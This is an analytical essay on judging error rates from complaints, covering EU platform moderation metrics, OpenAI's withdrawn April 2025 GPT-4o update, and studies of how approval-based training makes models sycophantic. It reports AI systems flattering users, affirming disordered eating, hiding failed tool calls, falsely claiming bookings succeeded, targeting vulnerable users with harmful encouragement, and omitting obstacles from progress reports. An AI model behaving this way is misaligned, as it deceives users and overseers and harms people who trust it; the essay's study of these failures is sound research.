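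This estimates how many mistakes there are, which is what most people want to know. But as with the insurance denials, the estimate depends almost entirely on a share that we can't learn from complaints, and a random audit that could measure that share would also measure the number of errors directly. Agarwal and colleagues avoid the estimate. Their method can show that a platform missed a target even if we know nothing about the people who didn't complain, but it can never show that the platform met one.

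### What platforms must publish

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many complaints they received and how they decided them, along with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The largest platforms report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

The Act doesn't define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out that the everyday meaning, the share of all decisions that are right, works badly when one outcome is much more common than the other. They argue for reporting recall together with precision, the share of removals that were correct. The European Commission later asked for all three figures in a common template for data collected from 1 July 2025 (*Implementing Regulation laying down templates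 concerning the transparency reporting obligations*).

Trujillo and colleagues collected the first results, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of the figures platforms reported for their own automated moderation.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

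YouTube's row shows why accuracy alone can mislead. If its three figures describe the same set of posts, then about 10,800 in every million broke the rules, and the automated system caught about 16 of those. It still classified about 98.9% of posts correctly, because it left alone the harmless posts that made up nearly all of the total. YouTube reported recall of 99.96% for adverts, so the very low recall for other content may reflect an unusual definition rather than a system that barely works.

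Definitions may also explain a drop in TikTok's reported accuracy. TikTok (2025) announced a rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, then reported 91.8% for the second half under the new template. A change in what it counted seems more likely than its moderation becoming that much worse in six months.

#### Accuracy figures made from appeals

Before the template, Meta's accuracy indicator was an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later undid. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta acknowledged that some restored posts had not been removed in error and that some posts removed in error were never restored, but still considered the rate a rough guide to accuracy.

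For Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Every language was above the overall rate of 4.1%, probably because that figure also covers Instagram and closed accounts. A platform that declared a single limit for its overall rate could meet it while removing far too many posts in some languages.

Appeals can't test an accuracy figure that is calculated from appeals. If a platform defines accuracy as the share of removals it didn't reverse, then 47,000 reversals in a million removals give an accuracy of 95.3% by definition. The platform could raise the figure just by granting fewer appeals.

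According to the DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook advised it in 2019 to publish reversal rates, but warned against using them as its only public measure of accuracy. The group also asked for precision and recall, which Facebook already used internally. Facebook's reply was non-committal.

The new template is an improvement because platforms must explain how they calculated each figure. But they may still base precision on complaints. Facebook's 96% is about 100% minus the earlier overturn rate. That could easily be a coincidence, and readers can check it against the explanation of the method.

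Meta now publishes other measures too. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts worldwide precision on Facebook at around 91% at the end of June 2026, so about 9% of enforcement actions were mistaken. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. The second figure looks much better mainly because it is a share of all content posted, rather than of enforcement actions. With hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter, 0.1% could still mean more than 100 million wrongful removals.

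#### Targets declared in advance

The Act requires platforms to report what happened, but not to say beforehand how many errors they will accept. Even a well-measured precision of 91% is therefore not a commitment, and the reversal check has no stated target to test. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish targets for precision and recall in advance, set without reference to appeals, and later report them alongside the numbers of reversals and confirmed misses.

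A platform that faces embarrassment for missing a target will be tempted to choose an easy one. They suggest requiring the platform to publish the target its managers use and to give a reason whenever that target changes. A regulator would still need a way to confirm that managers actually use the published target. Setting separate targets for every language and type of content would also be a burden, so they would require separate targets only where there are enough removals for the check to be informative. That would leave out many of the smaller languages, where an audit also has the fewest cases to sample.

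## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Social media companies use appeals to correct decisions one at a time, but when an AI developer trains a model on users' ratings, those ratings can affect every later answer. OpenAI used ratings this way in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people too much.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

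According to OpenAI, the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine.

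### How thumbs-up ratings entered the training

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. They included changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

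OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That can happen even if the primary signal itself stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

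candid: 0.8 − 0.2*w*  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.4. At 0.5 it scores 0.70 against the flattering answer's 0.75, so training favours flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

OpenAI knows what it put into the update and what its tests showed, but it is less certain what caused the sycophancy. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

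OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, puts more of the blame on feedback and says the company had focused too much on short-term reactions. It also says OpenAI normally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models, so the April signal probably added to that use.

OpenAI could have measured the new signal's contribution by training the same update without it and comparing the two models, but it reported no such comparison in either statement. The ratings plausibly pushed the model towards flattery, but this episode can't show how strongly, or whether training on preferences causes sycophancy in general.

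### Why the checks before release missed it

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
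| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Trial with a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy specifically, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests mainly covered attempts to misuse the model, and a user who wants to hear that their business plan is brilliant isn't misusing it.

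The user trial scored the new model largely by users' approval. Testing a model on new users can show that it has learned the quirks of a few earlier raters, but not that it has learned a bias the new users share with them. In the example above, users' ratings favour the flattering answer by 0.9 to 0.6, so a trial scored by ratings would show an improvement when training made the model more flattering. The score would keep rising with the flattery, at least until people found the praise absurd.

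Usage is a slightly different measure, since disappointed users may leave. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them, so heavier use could also be a sign of flattery.

Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong before the release. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to weigh their vague unease against good test scores and a successful trial, and it released the model because the trial users liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, because we don't know how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out to be fine.

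### How the public noticed within days

This episode is also good evidence against the claim that favourable errors go unreported. People noticed the flattery within days, and many of them were the users it was supposed to please. OpenAI was watching user feedback, among other things, when it decided to act that weekend.

The critics included Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, and Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, according to Fast Feed's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. Users objected that the model agreed with whatever they suggested, even harmful ideas and delusions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that several journalists had contacted him about the story by 30 April.

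These people had recognised the flattery. The user who asked for affirmations about hunger was only pretending to be ill, so that exchange was more like an inspection than a complaint. A user who believed they were a visionary had no reason to write to a forum about it. The outcry therefore shows that other people may report flattery on behalf of those who are taken in by it, but not that those who are taken in report it themselves.

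The number of users also helped expose the error. If one user in 10,000 found the praise absurd enough to complain in public, a trial with 100,000 users would include ten such people, and their ratings would hardly change the average. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and at the same rate 50,000 of them would complain. Public complaints can expose an error that most users like if a few people recognise it and others listen.

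Everyone was also using the same model, so a few people who reported ChatGPT's flattery could get it reduced for all users. By contrast, when one person reports being overpaid, a benefits office corrects that payment and learns little about the rest.

#### Would milder flattery have caused an outcry?

Withdrawing the update probably did not rid GPT-4o of sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, compares the faster version of GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o on a random sample of answers to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common in GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. More than three months after OpenAI withdrew the April update, GPT-4o was therefore still giving sycophantic answers three to four times as often as its successor.

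Some users may have complained about that too, but OpenAI kept the model until GPT-5 was ready. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. So noticeable flattery could evidently persist without forcing OpenAI to withdraw the model.

OpenAI calls these online measurements preliminary, and they give only the relative fall in sycophantic answers. The earlier rate might have been low even if it was three or four times the later one. The comparison does include flattery that nobody reported, because OpenAI sampled the answers at random.

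### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some users had become attached to the model, which The Decoder says was known for its people-pleasing style.

OpenAI (2026) describes the objections more kindly, saying that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model, especially for creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Warmth isn't sycophancy, since a kind friend can still tell someone that their plan won't work. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the protest doesn't show how many people missed being agreed with.

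Even so, the complaints were one-sided. People who lose a pleasant companion know what they have lost, but those who get candid advice about a bad plan usually don't know that the previous model would have praised it, so they have no reason to thank anyone for the change. A company that responds to the complaints it receives therefore has a reason to make its next model more agreeable, much as Prendergast's officials have a reason to approve doubtful requests.

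OpenAI responded to the feedback, which it said "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. These models gained a different personality and settings for warmth, enthusiasm and a friendly style. Letting people choose a tone may be a good compromise if the setting changes only how the model speaks, but it would be a bad one if a friendlier setting also made the model less willing to disagree.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Other developers could still build products on it then, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The 0.1% may understate the model's appeal, because if it covers all users, it includes many non-paying users who couldn't choose GPT-4o. But it suggests that the loudest protesters were a small minority. The same may have been true of those who complained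 in April.

### Sycophancy tests as a condition of release

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would hold back a model over behaviour or personality problems, even if trial users liked it and the only evidence against it was a tester's judgement. This second commitment addresses the April decision, when OpenAI gave more weight to the update's popularity than to its testers' doubts.

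OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback. That should help with advice people come to regret, but less with false beliefs, because people who still hold them may stay satisfied, as the ratings of Claude conversations suggest.

OpenAI used its measure of sycophancy as a reward signal to make GPT-5 less sycophantic. On a fixed set of prompts, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. If the same scoring method produced both the reward signal and the test results, some of that improvement could come from the model learning to avoid what the method penalizes rather than becoming less sycophantic. People who had not seen the automatic scores could check this by rating a sample of answers for sycophancy.

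OpenAI also reports the results without saying what score, if any, would have stopped the release. An outsider can see that the figure improved but can't tell whether OpenAI would have acted on a bad one. The same is true of platforms that report precision but declare no target.

OpenAI then added tests for more dangerous situations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Newer tests simulate long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. These tests would not catch a model that overpraises a short story.

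Later reports contain less about ordinary flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) has no sycophancy score in its sections on safety, health and factual errors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no heading for sycophancy in its chapters on those subjects or on alignment. OpenAI may still run the tests without publishing the results, or report them under another name. Without a comparable published score, readers can't tell whether the personality changes since August 2025 brought some of the flattery back.

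Users disagree about whether the flattery has lessened. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that it is as bad as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but they are too few to settle the question.

### Errors that users flag and errors found at random

OpenAI still uses complaints to decide which factual errors to test for. In May 2026 it tested GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts: typical requests for facts, difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and past conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. By July, the section on factual errors in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covered only the flagged conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that such conversations aren't representative of ordinary use.

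In conversations where users had flagged a factual error, the largest GPT-5.6 model made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, but was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged one. A developer that concentrates on reported mistakes would produce this pattern. The choice of conversations might also produce it, because if some of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.5, the test was harder on that model. A confident falsehood that the user believed would not have been flagged, so it would never have entered the test.

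OpenAI has also developed a method that doesn't depend on complaints. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for known kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are a random sample from users who allow this use of their data, OpenAI can use the results to estimate how common each kind will be after release.

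*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares this method with tests built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It examines 13 cases in which a kind of forbidden content later became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The random conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases, and the prompts chosen from past failures did so in seven, which is close to chance.

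The method can still be badly wrong. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would present calculations as web searches 1.7 times in 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. It also depends on a checker that can recognise the fault. OpenAI could apply the method to sycophancy, but if the checker favoured flattering answers, it would be no better than the April trial.

OpenAI already uses the method to look for some errors that users are unlikely to report. For GPT-5.6, it predicted that answers concealing the model's uncertainty would fall by 10% and that answers misrepresenting what work the model had completed would fall by about 30%. The two GPT-6.2 models, released in November, may have been worse than GPT-6 Astra at disclosing problems. According to OpenAI's report, summarised in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their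 work. A user will probably be pleased with such a description until they run into the obstacle.

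## Experiments on training models from approval

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. Other researchers have studied approval separately, by training small models on it or by working out its expected effects mathematically. Some show how raters' slight preference for answers that agree with them could become a strong tendency in a model. Others have found that open models were already sycophantic before preference training.

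### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user believes something false, and raters compare two answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user or correct the false belief. The raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual way to turn such choices into scores, sets the gap between two scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is ln(55/45), or about 0.2.

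Training pushes the model towards high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. In the standard mathematical idealisation, this has a simple effect on the choice between the two answers:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × score gap)

Here β is how strongly the training optimizes for approval. If β is 10, the odds of an agreeable answer rise by a factor of exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterward, even though the raters were almost indifferent.

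| Agreeable answers before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |

In the top row, a β of 1 reproduces the raters' 55%. At higher values of β, the model becomes more one-sided than the raters. In the bottom row, a model that nearly always corrected the user at the start is much harder to make one-sided.

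The same process can also reduce sycophancy. If the raters had preferred the correction by 55 to 45, training with a β of 10 would have cut agreement from 50% to 12%.

The value of 10 is illustrative, but a 55–45 preference is realistic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024), an early study at Anthropic, analysed 15,000 comparisons by crowdworkers. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

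Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general result about how training changes the frequency of sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. The change equals the covariance between agreement and exp(β × score), divided by the average of exp(β × score), with both calculated over the original model's answers. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when the covariance is positive. When β is small, meaning that training pushes only lightly toward high scores, the condition is that agreeable answers score higher on average than corrections.

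The simpler condition can fail under heavy training. Suppose nine in ten agreeable answers are mild, and raters prefer them to a correction by 55 to 45. The tenth is gushing, and raters prefer the correction by 90 to 10. Agreeable answers then score slightly lower on average than corrections, so very light training makes the model a little less agreeable. With a β of 10, gushing answers almost disappear, mild ones become more common, and a model that agreed half the time ends up agreeing 87% of the time. A developer could therefore remove the flattery that people complain about while increasing the milder flattery that draws no complaints.

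#### Testing the prediction

Shapira and his co-authors tested whether real preference models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as a user's tentative guess at the answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available preference models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average.

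To imitate harder training, the researchers then picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, as Anthropic did when it tested its own preference model. As the theory predicts, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeable answers had scored higher, and less common on the others.

On most questions, the scores favoured the correction. A model that had been through full reinforcement learning was still more sycophantic overall than its earlier version, but that is a single comparison. An average over many prompts can also hide opposite effects that cancel out, which may be one reason Anthropic's test found hardly any change.

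### Raters who see only part of the work

In these examples the raters could at least read the whole answer. When a model installs software or books a flight, raters may see only its report of what it did.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, divide the resulting misjudgements into overestimation, where the work looks better than it is, and underestimation, where it looks worse. On average,

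apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value, but another behaviour is really best. The one training finds looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first of these deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. Overjustification reduces underestimation, but only by sacrificing something of real value. They compare it to a PhD student who spends an hour with a supervisor going through last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

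The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, but not that the model intends to deceive. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, because they could then allow for what they can't see.

One of their examples is a model that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −6, and a failure with a hidden error −8, because the user will waste time finding out. If the record doesn't mention the program, a rater can't tell whether the model hid a failure or never tried, which is worth 0. A rater who assigns probability *p* to a hidden failure would value this silent record at −8*p*, which is better than −6 unless *p* is above 75%. Even a rater who suspects that half of all silent records hide failures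 would therefore reward the model for hiding its errors.

Raters can be too suspicious. Some programs print nothing when they install correctly, and a rater who distrusts silence will prefer a model that prints unnecessary detail as evidence that it did the job.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this kind of concealment in a language model. They had the small open model Llama 3 8B try to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Another language model simulated the users, who couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when they heard about it. After training on those ratings, the model claimed that bookings had succeeded, carried on as if it had never tried, or suggested that the user might not want to travel after all.

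Real travellers would discover the lie, but perhaps only after giving the model a thumbs up. OpenAI found similar behaviour in its GPT-6.2 models, which gave incomplete progress reports, although other parts of their training could also have caused this.

### Users who are easy to please

Everyone in the booking experiment had the same blind spot. Williams and colleagues also asked what happens when only a few users reward bad answers.

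In each round of training, simulated users wrote to the model and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers then retrained it on those ratings. In one setting, users confided in the model as if it were a therapist and said, for example, that they were tempted to take drugs. When all the users approved of encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to give it.

In a more realistic version, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. Their messages came with descriptions of them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% were described as independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earned good ratings from both, so training did not favor a compromise between them.

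In a trial with 10,000 such users, the model would harm 200 vulnerable people while pleasing them, and would advise the other 9,800 properly. Average ratings would look excellent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem, since the model scored the same on them as before training. A random audit would have a better chance if the auditor could recognise the harm, because about ten of every 500 conversations sampled would involve vulnerable users.

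The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a model, not how many real people would give them. The user descriptions also made vulnerable people easy to identify, though the model still targeted them when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Open models of up to 27 billion parameters developed the same kinds of behaviour.

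Paid raters should be harder to exploit, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn weaknesses that most raters share, but it can't tailor its flattery to an individual rater.

Flattery aimed at a small group might last much longer than the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which was obvious to many people. A later study at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), also supports OpenAI's concern about ChatGPT's memory of its users. It placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models tested, by 7 percentage points on average. This shows that models already adjust their agreement to the person they are talking to, though not that users' ratings taught them to do so, because the study didn't retrain the models.

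### Do raters prefer agreement?

The argument that approval causes sycophancy depends on raters liking agreement even when it is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three preference datasets. A language model judged how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a trial on 299 answers, its judgments about inappropriate agreement matched those of the human majority 92% of the time.

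| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | Users of a public website for comparing models | Annotators in five countries |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
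| Margin on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin on invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

They describe the overall preference for agreement as weak and point out that it was often strongest where agreement was right. For example, people who correctly say that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain should prefer an answer that confirms it.

But even a weak preference could be harmful if training enlarges it. Excluding ties, raters in the first two collections chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the earlier example. A model trained on such data might learn that agreement is generally rewarded, even if most of the agreement in the data was deserved. Bhattacharjee's team raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the three collections to test it.

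The result for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the most worrying. A margin of 23.4 points means raters who saw a difference chose the more agreeable answer at least 62% of the time, and more often if there were any ties. In Community Alignment, raters leaned slightly the other way, with a margin of −2.3 points. The study reports margins for any category with more than 100 pairs. With little more than 100, a margin could easily be off by ten points, so the −2.3 is compatible with no preference.

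Other evidence also suggests that people choosing between two answers favour agreement only modestly. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined requests for advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers validated the user's feelings 38% of the time, compared with 33% for the rejected ones, but both kinds of answer were about equally likely to accept a user's questionable assumptions. In the 2024 Anthropic study, crowdworkers who compared a persuasive defence of a misconception with a helpful correction usually chose the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

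### When sycophancy appears in training

Developers usually pre-train a base model on a huge amount of text, use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate examples of good answers, and then apply preference training. If preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should rise sharply at that last stage.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from every training stage. Their three tests measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, sides with the user's opinions, or is too gentle when giving advice. The table shows how preference training changed the scores, in percentage points.

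| | Abandons correct answers | Sides with opinions | Flatters in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| OLMo 3 | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |

Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four, but the average change across all nine was close to zero. By contrast, flattery in advice rose by 27 to 35 points between the base models and the end of supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came when its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers, after preference training.

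In the 2024 Anthropic study, Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during that training, but the researchers concluded that the earlier stages had probably contributed too.

#### Two kinds of giving in

A second study of open models agrees with much of this, but finds that different kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. Sometimes they put a claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes they waited for the model to answer and then said they didn't think that was right.

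A claim placed before the question swayed every base model, and a professor's claim swayed them more than one from a stranger described as usually wrong. When the user objected to an answer without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept it. Every later version gave in more often than its base model, even on questions where the two had been equally sure. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

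Yao and colleagues also explain why a count of changed answers can mislead. Suppose a model favours the correct answer by 3 units, and a user's remark shifts it 2 units towards a wrong one. The answer stays the same, but it would have changed if the lead had been 1 unit. Later training stages widened these leads, so a trained model can look less sycophantic because it is more certain, while giving the user's opinion just as much weight. It will also be harder to correct when it is wrong.

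This could explain some of the falls in Yang's table, but probably not all of Tülu 3's. Yao's team found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give way to an objection, even among equally certain answers. They also found that OLMo 2 gave way more with each training stage, which fits the rise Yang and colleagues measured in its successor.

The two studies got different results for base models, but their tests were also quite different. In Yang's test of pressure, base models abandoned correct answers in 59–78% of cases, while in Yao's they mostly kept them. Yang's team argued with the model in several steps, adding appeals to authority, reasons and citations, and used another model to judge its written answers. Yao's test used a bare objection, which gave the model nothing new to consider. A base model may well continue a convincing argument in the direction it was already going,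 even if the model has no tendency to give in to displeasure.

#### Approval that enters through the examples

Both studies suggest that preference training is unlikely to be the main source of sycophancy in these open models, but human approval could still contribute indirectly. Much of the data for supervised fine-tuning consists of answers written by more advanced models, which their developers had already trained on preferences. If raters had made such a model flattering, a second developer could copy the flattery by using its answers as examples. The flattery would then appear during fine-tuning, although it began with ratings of the earlier model. Yang's team raise this possibility but can't trace it, because the makers of those models don't publish their training data in enough detail.

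The researchers also argue that fine-tuning exposes models to more sycophancy because it uses between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training. This comparison may not mean much, because preference training learns from the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer. A small set of pairs that consistently favor the same kind of answer can therefore matter more than a large set of mildly flattering examples. In all three models, the chosen answers did score higher than the rejected ones on the researchers' internal measure of sycophancy.

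Yang and colleagues conclude that users' preferences may be less to blame than developers' choices of training data. That seems fair for these models, though training on users' ratings is also a developer's choice.

### Would live ratings have the same effect?

The open models learned from fixed datasets of compared answers. OpenAI's extra signal came from people pressing a button during their own conversations, and there are several reasons to expect this signal to be worse.

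In some preference data, the person who asks the question also judges the answer. Shapira's team conjecture that this makes the data more sycophantic, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to favour an answer that repeats it, and users who rate answers to their own questions share all of their own mistakes. The margins on invalid moral claims fit this idea. They were highest in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, lower among crowdworkers who only pretended to have written the request, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. But the three collections also differ in their questions, their raters and the models that wrote the answers, so comparing them doesn't properly test the conjecture.

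Chatbot Arena may understate the problem with thumbs-up ratings, because its users see two answers side by side and the candid one may alert them to a mistake. People who give a thumbs up have usually seen only one answer, like the participants in the earlier experiments on flattering advice.

Training on live ratings can also go through many rounds, whereas a fixed collection of answers contains only the flattery that earlier models produced. In Williams's experiments, the model could give a slightly more flattering answer, receive a better rating and go further in the next round. It also had information about each user, which a model trained by anonymous raters lacks.

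The findings therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The studies of open models explain where most of those models' sycophancy came from, and ordinary preference training seems to have added little. These studies are much weaker evidence about the effect of adding a strong signal from live users. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations, one with ratings from the people who wrote the questions and the other with ratings from strangers, then compare how often each agreed with false claims.

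### Changing the scores

If agreeable answers score too highly, the simplest remedy is to lower their scores. Shapira's team calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree with false beliefs more often than it did before. In the 55–45 example the penalty is 0.2, which cancels the raters' bias and brings agreement down from 88% to 50%. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent training from increasing agreement, theirs changes the rest of the model's behaviour the least.

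They did not test the penalty themselves, but cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty has two limitations. First, the developer needs a reliable way to detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, and a model trained to score well may learn to give agreeable answers that the detector misses. Second, the penalty is designed only to return the model to its original rate of agreement, which is too high if Yang's team are right that models are already very sycophantic at that point.

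In the 2024 Anthropic study, researchers showed the preference model an exchange in which the user asked for truthful responses before it scored each answer. The model then chose less sycophantic answers than it did without the request, but there was still a lot of room for improvement. When the researchers sampled 4,096 deliberately sycophantic answers to each of the hardest misconceptions and had the ordinary preference model choose the best, its choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time.

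Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against written criteria, but the criteria can bring the bias back. Bhattacharjee's team chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because these seemed likely to favour sycophancy, then had a model write criteria for them. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

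For each of 20 values, researchers trained one copy of a small model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria that emphasised its opposite. After ten training steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points higher on average in the first group. After 1,000 steps it was 3 points higher, and it was higher for all 20 values. Training clearly enlarged a bias in the scores, though the effect was modest. When the researchers picked values at random instead, inappropriate agreement was higher in the first group for some values and lower for others.

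### Changing the training data

Preference training can reduce sycophancy if the preference pairs are well chosen. *ELEPHANT* collected requests for advice along with answers from people. It marked a model's non-validating answer as preferred when the human answer hadn't validated the user, and the validating answer as preferred when it had. It then trained Llama 3 8B on these pairs.

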